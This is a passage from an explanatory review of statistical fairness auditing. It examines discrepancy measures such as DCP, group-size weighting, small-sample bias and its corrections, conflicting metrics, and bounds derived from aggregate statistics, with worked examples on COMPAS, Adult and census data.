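DCP therefore keeps the consistent meaning that Sabato and colleagues value, but its maximum depends on the population. This does not affect comparisons between two classifiers tested on the same people, because they have the same maximum. For different populations, one could divide DCP by its maximum, which gives 44.4% in every row of the table. But the result is the share of the smaller group that deviates, and no longer a fraction of all patients.

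### Counting people or protecting groups

The argument for weighting by size is that every person then counts equally. Narrow misses 800 additional patients and Wide misses 1,000, so a rule that ranks Narrow as worse gives each member of the smallest group more weight than other patients. *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (2023) adds that the weighting stops designers from fitting a classifier to tiny fractions of the population.

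Equal weights also make some results depend on how the auditor draws the groups. If the auditor split the example's 90% group into nine equal groups with the same false negative rate, Narrow's average distance from the unweighted mean would fall from 17.8 to 6.6 points, even though everyone was treated the same as before. DCP would stay at 0.89% of patients, and the difference between the highest and lowest rates at 40 points.

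Foulds and colleagues compare size weighting to total utilitarianism, which can justify benefiting a large group at the expense of a small one if the total rises. They still consider size weighting a valid notion of fairness, and acknowledge that Kearns and colleagues' formula would lose its statistical guarantee without the weight.

As with rare outcomes, the decision at hand determines the choice of measure, here whether to weight groups by size. Planning follow-up care, or minimizing the number of people a disparity affects, calls for a weighted measure. Unweighted rates are better for deciding whether a test is safe for a particular group or whether an employer has discriminated against one. They are also better for comparing regions with different populations.

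Researchers who study health inequality face the same choice. *Discounting Health Grades for Disparity* describes a 2021 report card for Wisconsin whose designers chose a population-weighted variance after considering their audience, purpose and data. In the screening example, that measure would rank Narrow as worse than Wide despite the weights, because squaring makes large distances count for more (the square roots of the two variances are 5.6 and 3.0 points). The choice does not always change the conclusion. *Time trends in ethnic inequalities in child health and nutrition* compares six summary measures, each on an absolute and a relative scale, using data from 59 low- and middle-income countries with different numbers of ethnic groups. All twelve combinations gave very similar results for any given health outcome.

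## Small samples and conflicting verdicts

The examples so far treat each group's rate as known exactly, but an auditor usually has only a sample. In a sample, the groups' rates differ by chance even if the classifier treats everyone alike. Most measures ignore the direction of a difference, so these chance differences do not cancel out, and a fair classifier looks somewhat unfair.

### Chance differences between groups

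Suppose a test misses 20% of patients in each of two groups, and an auditor checks 100 patients from each. One sample might give miss rates of 17% and 24%, another 22% and 19%. Over many samples, the signed gap averages zero, but the absolute gap averages about 4.5 points. (The standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8/100), or 5.7 points, and a normally distributed error has an average size of about 0.8 standard errors.) With 10,000 patients per group, the average absolute gap would be about 0.45 points.

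The excess is largest when the true gap is small. If the true gap is many standard errors from zero, the measured gap has the same sign in almost every sample, so the errors cancel on average. The excess is too small to explain the COMPAS figures. If Black and white defendants had identical error rates, equal to the pooled rates, samples of this size would show an average false positive gap of about 1.3 points and an average DCP of about 1.1%. The actual values are 21.4 points and 12.5%.

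Lum and colleagues tested six meta-metrics, their term for summaries of many groups' rates. In simulations that divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, all six were too high on average, and the excess grew as the groups became smaller. This bias can distort comparisons between attributes. If a spam filter correctly classifies 80% of the messages from every group, chance alone produces a standard deviation in measured accuracy of about 2.2 points across 15 age groups and 3.6 points across 40 language groups, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that language matters more than age.

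For the variance of the groups' rates, the excess has an exact formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average of σ_k²

where σ_k is the standard error of group k's rate. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the last term and replace any negative result with zero. The statistician William Cochran published this correction in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of many studies have long used it.

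One simulation has 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in every group. The sampling variance of each group's measured accuracy, σ_k², is 0.8 × 0.2/50, or 0.0032. The measured variance between groups therefore averages 0.0032, a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, although the true variance is zero. Subtracting the estimated noise brings the average close to zero. Replacing negative variance estimates with zero brings back a small upward bias when the groups are equal, because negative errors can no longer offset positive ones. When true accuracy instead ranges evenly from 10% to 90%, noise adds only about 0.004 to a true variance of 0.055.

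The correction is not enough for a bootstrap interval, which an auditor gets by repeatedly resampling the data and recalculating the measure. Each resample adds a second layer of noise. With 100 equally accurate groups, nominal 95% intervals missed the true variance in all 1,000 simulated datasets, with or without the first correction. Lum and colleagues then subtracted the noise from both layers. If Y is the rate in a resampled group of n people, the amount for that group is

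2Y(1 − Y)/n − Y(1 − Y)/n²

In four scenarios, these intervals contained the true variance 93.0% to 99.7% of the time. The correction changed the conclusion on the Adult income data, where the uncorrected intervals for variation in true positive rates excluded zero for both race and age, but the doubly corrected ones included it. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people.

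*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) considers audits where each person's group membership is known only as an estimated probability. Earlier researchers had derived the bias this causes for selection rates. The paper derives it for other measures too, including error rates, and gives a plausible range for its size. Ceross and Zhu also cite methods by Cherian and Candès for bounding disparities in many subgroups at once, and Bayesian comparisons by Barrainkua and colleagues.

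### DCP and groups without errors

Sabato and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that any inaccuracy in the estimated population leads to "at most the same amount of inaccuracy in DCP". Sabato and Yom-Tov make a similar claim, but an earlier example with a 5% error rate contradicted it. The claim fails by a much larger factor when errors are rare.

Neither paper defines the distance between the estimated population and the true one. A natural choice is total variation distance, the smallest share of people whose records would have to change to turn one population into the other. Suppose a test wrongly diagnoses 1% of healthy people in every group, so DCP is zero. Of 100,000 healthy people, 500 belong to one group, and five of those 500 are wrongly diagnosed. If the auditor's records show all five as correctly diagnosed, the distance is 5 in 100,000, or 0.005%, but DCP rises from 0 to 0.5%,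 which is 100 times that distance.

The rise comes from η, the share of a group that must deviate from the baseline, which is 1 when the group's error rate is 0 and the baseline's is not. If the baseline is 1%, all 500 people in the group deviate; if it is 0, the 995 misdiagnosed people in other groups do. DCP uses the smaller number, 500. With an error rate of 0.1% and a small enough group, DCP would change by 1,000 times as much as the data, so no fixed multiple would make the claim true.

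The same five records raise the minimal-change fraction by exactly 0.005%. They raise the gap between the highest and lowest rates from 0 to 1 percentage point, a larger increase than in DCP, and make the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest undefined. DCP is no more fragile here than the gap or the ratio, which are both common measures, but it lacks the stability claimed for it.

A weaker version of the claim is true. If the auditor's data omit a share ε of the population and are otherwise accurate, the true DCP can exceed the measured one by at most ε, because removing the omitted people and then everyone who deviates in the data leaves a population that satisfies equalized odds. The measured DCP can still be far too high, for instance if the five omitted people are the small group's five misdiagnosed members.

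### Many small groups

A group in a sample often has no errors by luck. If the true error rate is 1%, a group of n people has no errors with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 61% for 50 people and 0.7% for 500. DCP treats the observed zero as the group's true error rate.

Every member of an error-free group deviates from any baseline above zero, and every mislabelled person deviates from a baseline of zero. For each true label, DCP is therefore at least the share of the population in error-free groups or the share the classifier mislabels, whichever is smaller. If many groups are small, the first share is usually larger, and DCP then reaches its upper limit, the error rate.

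The table shows the effect for a fair test that wrongly diagnoses 1% of healthy people in every group. In this example, there are a very large number of equally sized groups, so the numbers of false diagnoses follow the binomial distribution. DCP is the smallest total of the deviating shares across all possible baselines. The true value of the last three measures is zero in every row.

| Healthy people per group | Groups with no errors | Standard deviation of rates (points) | Minimal-change fraction | DCP |
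|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 1.41 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.44 | 0.35% | 1.00% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.31 | 0.25% | 0.81% |
| 10,000 | almost none | 0.10 | 0.08% | 0.26% |

Even with 1,000 people per group, DCP is equivalent to counting four fifths of the mistakes as departures from common treatment, although hardly any group is free of errors. When errors are rare, explaining a rate below the baseline takes more people than explaining one above it, so the minimization produces a low baseline, and most errors above it count as deviations.

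A DCP close to the error rate is therefore a warning that chance may be responsible. Chance could explain why two of the census decision trees have a DCP that matches their error rate, but so could real differences between states. An auditor can estimate the contribution of chance by shuffling the group labels among people with the same true label, recalculating DCP, and repeating this many times. The average estimates what DCP would be if group membership had no connection with the predictions. Lum and colleagues' subtraction can't replace this procedure because it relies on the variance formula.

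### Small groups in published audits

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* shows how a few people can determine an audit's conclusion. It applies Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which sets a separate cut-off for each group, to up to three kinds of model in each of eight evaluations. In 14 of the 21 combinations of model and evaluation, the selection-rate gap was originally above 20 points. The tool narrowed the gap in nine of these and widened it in the other five.

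Four of the five failures came from COMPAS and Folktables, a collection of US census data. The COMPAS test set had 1,235 defendants, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. A selection rate for one person is either 0% or 100%, and Fairlearn sets no minimum group size when it calculates the gap between the highest and lowest rates. For a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, the gap fell from 0.857 to 0.571. These values are six sevenths and four sevenths, as one would expect if the Asian and Native American groups had the highest and lowest rates.

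Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test records removes only eight COMPAS defendants and 30 of the 20,000 people in the Folktables test set. The tool then narrows the gap for all six models trained on these datasets. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the tool widens the gap from 0.545 to 0.714 when all groups are included, but narrows it from 0.385 to 0.187 when the small groups are left out. Across all datasets, the number of models whose gap narrows rises from nine of 14 to 13 of 14. (Two of the eight evaluations use the same law-school data, and counting those data once gives 10 of 11 or 11 of 12.) The one exception was a random forest that predicted students' results, and its gap also narrowed when the cut-offs came from records that the model had not trained on.

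A minimum group size makes the figures more stable but removes the smallest minorities from the audit. Lum and colleagues object that this may further marginalize those groups. An auditor who uses a minimum can still publish the counts for the omitted groups and look for more data about them.

Ratios are also unstable in small groups. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) reports ratios of positive-prediction rates for a model trained with five random seeds. For gender, where one group had only 69 documents, the average ratio rose from 2.44 to 3.56 after the fairness method was applied, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.73 across seeds. The paper bases its conclusions on differences rather than the ratio. But a rate near 50% in a group of 69 has a standard error of about 6 points, so differences involving that group are uncertain too.

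### Deciding whether a change is real

Comparing two models adds another difficulty, because each model's gap has its own upward bias. Ceross and Zhu study audits that compare an updated model with the original on the same people. They subtract the original model's absolute gap from the updated model's and average the result over ten reporting periods.

In one example, the original model has a rate of 50% in both groups, while the updated model has 50% in one and 55% in the other, so the gap truly grows by 5 points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the original model's measured gap averages 1.99 points, although its true gap is zero. The updated model's measured gap averages only 0.04 points too high, so the measured increase averages 3.05 points. Averaging over ten periods reduces the random variation to about a third but leaves the bias unchanged, so the interval narrows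 around the wrong value. In 2,000 simulated audits, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true change only 12% of the time. Yet 58% of the audits led to the correct conclusion that the gap had grown, and none led to a wrong one, because an interval can exclude the true value of 5 points and still lie well above zero.

The main comparison uses another 2,000 simulated audits of gaps in true positive rates, covering 20 histories of model updates with 1,250 people per period. An audit counts as showing a reduction or an increase only if the whole interval lies more than half a point from zero. The percentile interval takes the middle 95% of the resampled estimates. The basic interval reflects that range around the original estimate, which keeps its width but changes its position. The last version of the interval also resamples fewer people.

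| Interval | Contains the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.2% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.6% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
| Basic, smaller resamples | 78.6% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

Methods that reach a conclusion more often produce more correct conclusions but also more wrong ones. Among audits that reached a conclusion, the share that were wrong was 3.7% with the first method, 10.3% with the second and 11.2% with the third. With the third method, 20 audits wrongly declared that the disparity had fallen, and in eight of these it had grown by more than half a point. A company that picked the method giving the clearest answers would also increase its risk of false reassurance. Ceross and Zhu recommend setting the margin before looking at the results and justifying the choice of method for the particular comparison.

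In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) give a rule for deciding after an audit whether to correct the model, collect more data, monitor or do nothing. The decision depends on the size of the gap, the estimated probability that the true gap exceeds a chosen threshold, the width of the confidence interval and the number of people in the smaller group whose true label is positive.

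In the simulations, acting on the gap alone raised false alarms in 37.4% of cases that needed no correction and missed 16.1% of real biases. The combined rule reduced these figures to 3.7% and 4.8%. Relying only on statistical precision missed 44.8% of real biases. Although both kinds of mistake became much rarer, the average penalty for decisions fell by only 19%, presumably because waiting for more data is also penalized. The combined rule did worst when real bias was rare. After calibration, its penalty in that setting was 54.5% higher than the best rule's, because it waited too long to act.

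Fan and Wang also applied the rule to 38 audits of benchmark datasets. The recommendation based on the gap alone was to correct the model in 32 of them. The combined rule kept that recommendation in eight audits, changed it to collecting more data in 20, and changed it to monitoring in four. Nobody knows the right answer for these audits, so the figures show how much the recommendations depend on the strength of the evidence, but not how often the new ones are correct.

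### When measures disagree

Measures can conflict even when the rates are exact, so more data would not settle every disagreement. In the eight-domain evaluation, a gradient boosting model of loan default at first predicted default 2.778 times as often for the lowest income quartile of borrowers as for the highest. ThresholdOptimizer brought this ratio to 0.973, close to parity. But the predicted default rate rose from under 4% to about 40% in every quartile, although only about 20% of borrowers defaulted. The ratio alone does not show this levelling down. The fairness constraint may not be the only cause, since the tool also changed the objective by choosing cut-offs to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

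Two fairness measures conflict in the same evaluation of an agricultural loan model. The ratio of predicted default rates between partnerships and corporations moved from 0.653 to 1.042, close to parity, while the gap across all business types grew from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. The ratio compares two chosen types, while the gap compares the types with the highest and lowest rates. Predicted default rates also rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, and the same relative difference produces a larger gap when rates are higher.

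Changing how records are weighted can also reverse a result. Ceross and Zhu compared updated and original employment models on census records from 29 US states. Updating reduced the racial gap in false positive rates by 0.69 points on average when every record counted equally, but increased it by 0.53 points when each record was weighted by the number of people it represents. Both calculations used the same predictions, and the false positive rate for Black people rose in both.

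Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tries to express such conflicts as a single number. Alsayed tests two face-recognition models on a public photo collection and groups people by the first letter of their names, so the results do not measure demographic bias. The Fairness Disagreement Index compares every pair of metrics and averages the differences in the groups' scores and ranks. A value of 0 means complete agreement. The reported values are 1.10 to 1.14 for one model and 0.99 to 1.05 for the other, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement.

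The study's own table of group results does not support that interpretation:

| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

All three metrics rank A best and D worst. On these figures, the published formula gives an index of 0.91 with accuracy unchanged, because high accuracy is good while high error rates are bad. Replacing accuracy with the overall error rate makes high values bad in every column and reduces the index to 0.02. Most of the reported disagreement may therefore come from mixing scales that run in opposite directions. The figures are also inconsistent. Accuracy must lie between 1 minus the false positive rate and 1 minus the false negative rate, so group A's should be between 0.95 and 0.97, but it is given as 0.90.

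Alsayed also reports that the gap in false positive rates approaches zero at strict thresholds while the gap in false negative rates approaches one. That is a real conflict, and publishing both rates for each group would reveal it without an index.

None of these studies calculates DCP, so they do not show how often it would rank real classifiers differently from a rate gap. In 2022, Sabato and colleagues used arguments to compare DCP with differences and ratios, but they did not score the same classifiers with both kinds of measure. The experiments in the DCP papers mainly test how closely one can calculate or bound DCP.

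Sabato and colleagues argue for DCP mainly on the grounds that it is interpretable, but none of the studies tests which measure people understand better. A researcher could test this by explaining the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates to some readers and its DCP to others, then asking all of them who is worse off and how many ratings would have to change.

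## Auditing when only aggregate statistics are known

An outside auditor may have no individual records. In the health-insurance example, the auditor knows only each group's share of the population (w), base rate (π) and selection rate (p). Sabato and Yom-Tov work out what the auditor can infer from these figures about a classifier whose confusion matrices nobody outside the company has seen.

### Two explanations of the same figures

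Their example has two regions, each with half of the population. In the left region, 30% of people are truly positive and the classifier labels 50% positive. In the right region, both figures are 70%. For each region, the selection-rate formula gives one equation with two unknowns, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Many pairs of confusion matrices therefore fit, including these two:

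| | Most accurate | Fair |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, left | 28.6% | 35% |
| False positive rate, right | 0% | 35% |
| False negative rate, both regions | 0% | 15% |
| Error rate | 10% | 25% |
| DCP | 10% | 0% |

The classifier's error rate must be at least 10%. In the left region, it labels too many people positive, and the excess is 20% of the region's population. It must be wrong about at least that many people, who make up 10% of the whole population. In general, the smallest possible error rate is the sum of w × |π − p| over the groups.

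If the classifier satisfies equalized odds, both regions have the same pair of rates, and the two equations have a single solution. An auditor who knew that the developer's training method guarantees equalized odds could therefore conclude, without seeing any predictions, that the error rate is exactly 25%.

### Minimizing the discrepancy

Most classifiers are neither perfectly fair nor as accurate as the aggregate statistics allow. For these classifiers, Sabato and Yom-Tov use the discrepancy, β × DCP + (1 − β) × error, and find its smallest value over all confusion matrices that fit the statistics. The real classifier's matrices are among them, so its discrepancy is at least this minimum.

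The search has to deal with two unknown rates for every group and two more for the baseline. It becomes manageable in three steps.

1. A group's false positive rate determines its false negative rate, because FNR = 1 − p/π + FPR × (1 − π)/π. Each group therefore has only one unknown.
2. For a given baseline, a group's contribution to the discrepancy is a convex curve made of straight pieces. Its lowest point is at one end of the allowed range, or where one of the group's two error rates equals the baseline's. That leaves at most four values to try.
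3. For the baseline itself, Sabato and Yom-Tov prove that it is enough to check a finite list of pairs of rates and run a one-dimensional search for each group.

The procedure finds the minimum to within any tolerance the user chooses. A simple grid search over baselines would be impractical for rare diseases, because at rates of about one in a million it would need around a trillion points.

Setting β to 0 gives the smallest possible error rate, and setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible DCP. Values in between trace a trade-off curve. In the two-region example, the curve is a straight line:

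error ≥ 25% − 1.5 × DCP

If DCP is at most 4%, the error rate must be at least 19%. If the error rate is at most 13%, DCP must be at least 8%.

The minimization usually returns only the two ends of this line, so an auditor has to connect them with a straight line, not steps. For example, a classifier with a DCP of 4.3% and an error rate of 18.6% also fits the figures, but an auditor who assumed that the error rate stays at 25% until DCP reaches 10% would wrongly rule it out.

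### Whether the sum means anything

The share of people treated unfairly and the share misclassified can be added, but that does not make the two harms comparable. The weight β sets their relative importance, so at β = 3/4, treating one person unfairly counts three times as much as misclassifying one. In the two-region example, the most accurate solution has the lower discrepancy when β is below 0.6, and the fair solution does when β is above 0.6. The minimum discrepancy cannot be used to judge the harm of using the classifier until someone decides how much unfair treatment should count relative to misclassification.

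The two shares can also overlap. In the most accurate solution, the best baseline makes no mistakes, so the 10% of people who deviate from it are the same 10% whom the classifier mislabels, and the sum counts each of them twice. That might be justified if a mistake is worse when it affects only one region. But the sum also counts any deviating people whom the classifier labels correctly.

The trade-off curve avoids this problem because it keeps the two quantities separate and uses β only to find points on the curve. The quantities also do not need a common unit, so an auditor could plot the error rate against a gap in percentage points and read the curve the same way.

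### How close the bound comes

To test how close the bound is to the true DCP, Sabato and Yom-Tov trained classifiers for which they could calculate both. They used about 1.1 million records from the 1990 US census, with the state where a person worked as the protected attribute. Each classification problem was to predict whether one attribute had a particular value (or, for attributes with many values, was above a cut-off). They dropped problems in which more than 99% of people had the same label, which left 410. For each one, they trained a linear classifier and a decision tree on half of the records and calculated the bound and the true DCP on the other half.

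The median lower bound was 48% of the true DCP for the linear classifiers and 23% for the trees. For 97% of the classifiers, the bound was at least 10% of the true DCP. (The label on the paper's chart inverts this ratio, which must be a mistake because a lower bound cannot exceed the true value.) Sabato and Yom-Tov suggest that trees may be inherently less fair because they make decisions locally.

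A better algorithm would not bring the bound closer to the true DCP, because the bound is already the smallest DCP that fits the figures. An auditor would need the confusion matrices to find the true value. Multiplying the bound by two or four would not give a reliable estimate, since the ratio varies widely and the auditor may not know what kind of classifier the company uses. A high bound is evidence of unequal error rates, but the rates may still be unequal when the bound is low.

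For classifiers with more than two labels, Sabato and colleagues again combine a lower bound with a local search. Only the lower bound can prove that a classifier is unfair, but the search can show how little the aggregates reveal. For the decision tree that predicts types of delivery, with the payer as the protected attribute, the search found matrices with a DCP of only 0.05%, while the true value is between 1.74% and 1.89%.

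### Cancer searches and election polls

Sabato and Yom-Tov also applied the method to cases where nobody knows the true confusion matrices. In one study, they labelled Bing users as having a particular cancer if the users had typed a phrase such as "I have" or "diagnosed with" followed by its name in the first half of 2019. They excluded queries that mentioned relatives or pets, or that asked how to tell whether one has the disease. They took the true rate of each cancer in each state from official statistics. They dropped eight of the 18 cancers because the number of users labelled positive was more than double or less than half what the true rate implied.

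The results for the other ten are relative to the number of patients. DCP is at least 12% for breast cancer and at least about three times that for stomach cancer. If the thyroid cancer classifier has a DCP of no more than 18%, its error rate is at least 35%. With unfairness weighted three times as heavily as error, the lowest possible discrepancy is 0.23 for breast cancer and 0.42 for stomach cancer. Sabato and Yom-Tov concluded that the lung cancer classifier was the most promising for a later study, and that many of the others were certain to do badly on both measures.

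These bounds assume that the aggregate figures describe one population exactly. But the true rates cover all residents of a state, while the predictions cover Bing users, so differences between those populations can also raise the bound. Sabato and Yom-Tov mention differences in health literacy between states as another possible cause. They also report a "strong correlation" of 0.50 between a cancer's unfairness value and its cost of care. With only nine cancers in their chart, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in six.

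The second study treats ten polls from the 2016 US presidential election as if each came from a classifier that predicted whether a person would vote for the Democratic candidate. The poll's forecast for a state is the predicted share, and the election result is the true share. The smallest possible error rate is then the average absolute difference between the two shares, weighted by state population. DCP adds information about the pattern of these differences. Of two polls dated November 6, one has the lower error bound if DCP is above 5%, but its DCP, unlike the other's, cannot be below 5%. Sabato and Yom-Tov suggest that this may hint at a more biased polling method. The classifier is hypothetical, however, because a pollster estimates state totals and need not predict any individual's vote.

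### Why two groups give weak bounds

Under equalized odds, every group has the same false positive rate f and true positive rate t, so the selection-rate formula becomes

p = f + (t − f) × π

If one plots each group's predicted share p against its true share π, all the points must lie on one straight line. Fifty states will rarely line up unless the classifier is fair. Two points with different values of π always do. With two equations and two unknowns, the figures can rule out equalized odds only if the solution is impossible, such as a negative false positive rate. (Errors in the published figures can also push points off the line, so a small positive bound may reflect inaccurate data.)

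Sabato and Yom-Tov demonstrate this with their nearest-neighbour classifier to predict high incomes in the Adult dataset and their logistic regression to predict reoffending. They trained the regression themselves on ProPublica's data, so it is not the commercial COMPAS tool.

| Dataset | Group | Share of population | Truly positive | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Women | 33.30% | 10.88% | 8.45% |
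| Adult | Men | 66.70% | 29.98% | 27.21% |
| COMPAS data | Black | 59.01% | 54.57% | 51.56% |
| COMPAS data | White | 40.99% | 37.96% | 28.15% |

For Adult, the line through the two points gives a false positive rate of −2.2%. This is only slightly below the possible range, so a small departure from equalized odds is enough to explain the figures. The bound is 0.52%, about a tenth of the true DCP of 5.10%. For the logistic regression, the line gives a false positive rate of −25% and a true positive rate of 116%. These are further outside the possible range, so the bound is higher, at 3.34%, but still less than a third of the true DCP of 10.44%.

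Having more than two groups does not help if nearly everyone belongs to two of them. Adult has five racial categories, but about 95% of the people are Black or white, and the bound for race is 0.27%, while the true DCP is 4.79%.

Both classifiers in the table predict too few positives in each group. The best case for each has no false positives and minimizes both DCP and error, so the trade-off curve is a single point.

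The same calculation for the commercial COMPAS scores, using ProPublica's counts, gives a lower bound of 5.5%, compared with the true value of 12.5%. In this best case, every Black defendant with a new arrest gets a higher-risk rating, and the false positive rate is 15.2% in both groups. The published totals then imply that COMPAS misses about 338 of the 966 white defendants with a new arrest, or 5.5% of all 6,150 defendants.

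### Bounds on gaps from the same figures

The same approach works for any measure that depends only on the confusion matrices and masses. The auditor looks for the measure's smallest value over the matrices that fit the known statistics, and for many gaps that value is easier to find than it is for DCP. The selection-rate gap needs no bound because the auditor already knows both selection rates.

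On the Adult data, the larger of the two equalized-odds gaps must be at least 3.9 points. If the classifier makes no false positives among women, it finds 8.45/10.88, or 77.7%, of those with high incomes. With the same true and false positive rates for men, it would label 0.777 × 29.98%, or 23.3%, of them positive, but it labels 27.2% positive. Raising both rates for men by 3.9 points closes the difference, and no smaller increase can. Allowing false positives among women only makes the required increase larger.

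| Measure | Adult, by sex | COMPAS logistic regression, by race |
|---|---|---|
| DCP, true value | 5.10% | 10.44% |
| DCP, lower bound | 0.52% | 3.34% |
| Minimal-change fraction, lower bound | 0.47% | 3.2% |
| Larger equalized-odds gap, lower bound | 3.9 points | 11.1 points |
| Selection-rate gap, exact | 18.8 points | 23.4 points |

With many groups, finding the smallest possible equalized-odds gap is a linear program, which ordinary software can solve exactly, but DCP needs the special procedure described above.

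### Bounds from other incomplete data

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider a lender that has individual decisions and repayment records but not its customers' race. A second dataset, such as the census, gives the racial make-up of each postcode or surname. They prove that the two datasets together generally cannot determine the gaps between racial groups in selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates, and derive the tightest possible range for each gap. For two groups, the range has an explicit formula.

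Suppose that in one postcode 60% of applicants belong to group A and 40% to group B, and the lender approves 70% of all applicants. If it approves everyone in B, the remaining approvals, equal to 30% of all applicants, must come from A, whose approval rate is then 50%. If it approves everyone in A, approvals equal to only 10% of all applicants are left for B, whose rate is then 25%. A's rate minus B's could therefore be anything from −50 to +75 percentage points. The range narrows as postcodes become more segregated, and shrinks to a single value if everyone in each postcode belongs to one group. Kallus and colleagues found wide ranges for mortgage lending, using location and income as proxies for race, and narrow ranges for doses of the drug warfarin, using genetic proxies.

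In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) also combine two datasets that share some variables, and list the joint distributions that fit both. In 25,000 simulated audits, the resulting ranges always contained the true selection-rate gap and ratio, but they were wide. Their average width was 57 points for the gap, on a scale from −100 to +100, and 1.83 for the ratio. Still, for a classifier trained on Adult, every possible ratio was below 0.8, so the auditor could be sure that it failed the four-fifths test. Ramineni and colleagues do not cover error-rate gaps, and they tested the ranges only on problems with three yes-or-no variables.

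*Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) is closer to Sabato and Yom-Tov's setting because it uses figures for whole areas. It derives the tightest bounds on the difference between two groups' averages, given assumptions about the direction of certain associations, and applies them to partisan differences in Covid-19 vaccination. Rho's *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses COMPAS data to bound a different kind of measure, based on how a decision would change if a person's race, age or sex were different.

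The usual alternative to a range is to guess each person's race and calculate a single figure. Using linked voter and insurance records from North Carolina, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that the errors in these guesses depend on a neighbourhood's racial make-up and wealth. Regressions that use the guesses therefore mix the effects of different groups.

An auditor needs an upper bound on a classifier's unfairness to clear it. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) describes earlier work by Bharti, Yi and Sulam that bounds equalized-odds gaps using how often the guessed group is wrong and how the classifier performs on the guessed groups. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) calculates upper bounds for common measures on 14 datasets, allowing for biased measurements. Even a small measurement bias could make a measured value meaningless.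 Demographic parity was less sensitive to bias than measures that use true labels, and the equalized-odds gap, taken as the larger of the two error-rate gaps, was more sensitive than either gap alone.
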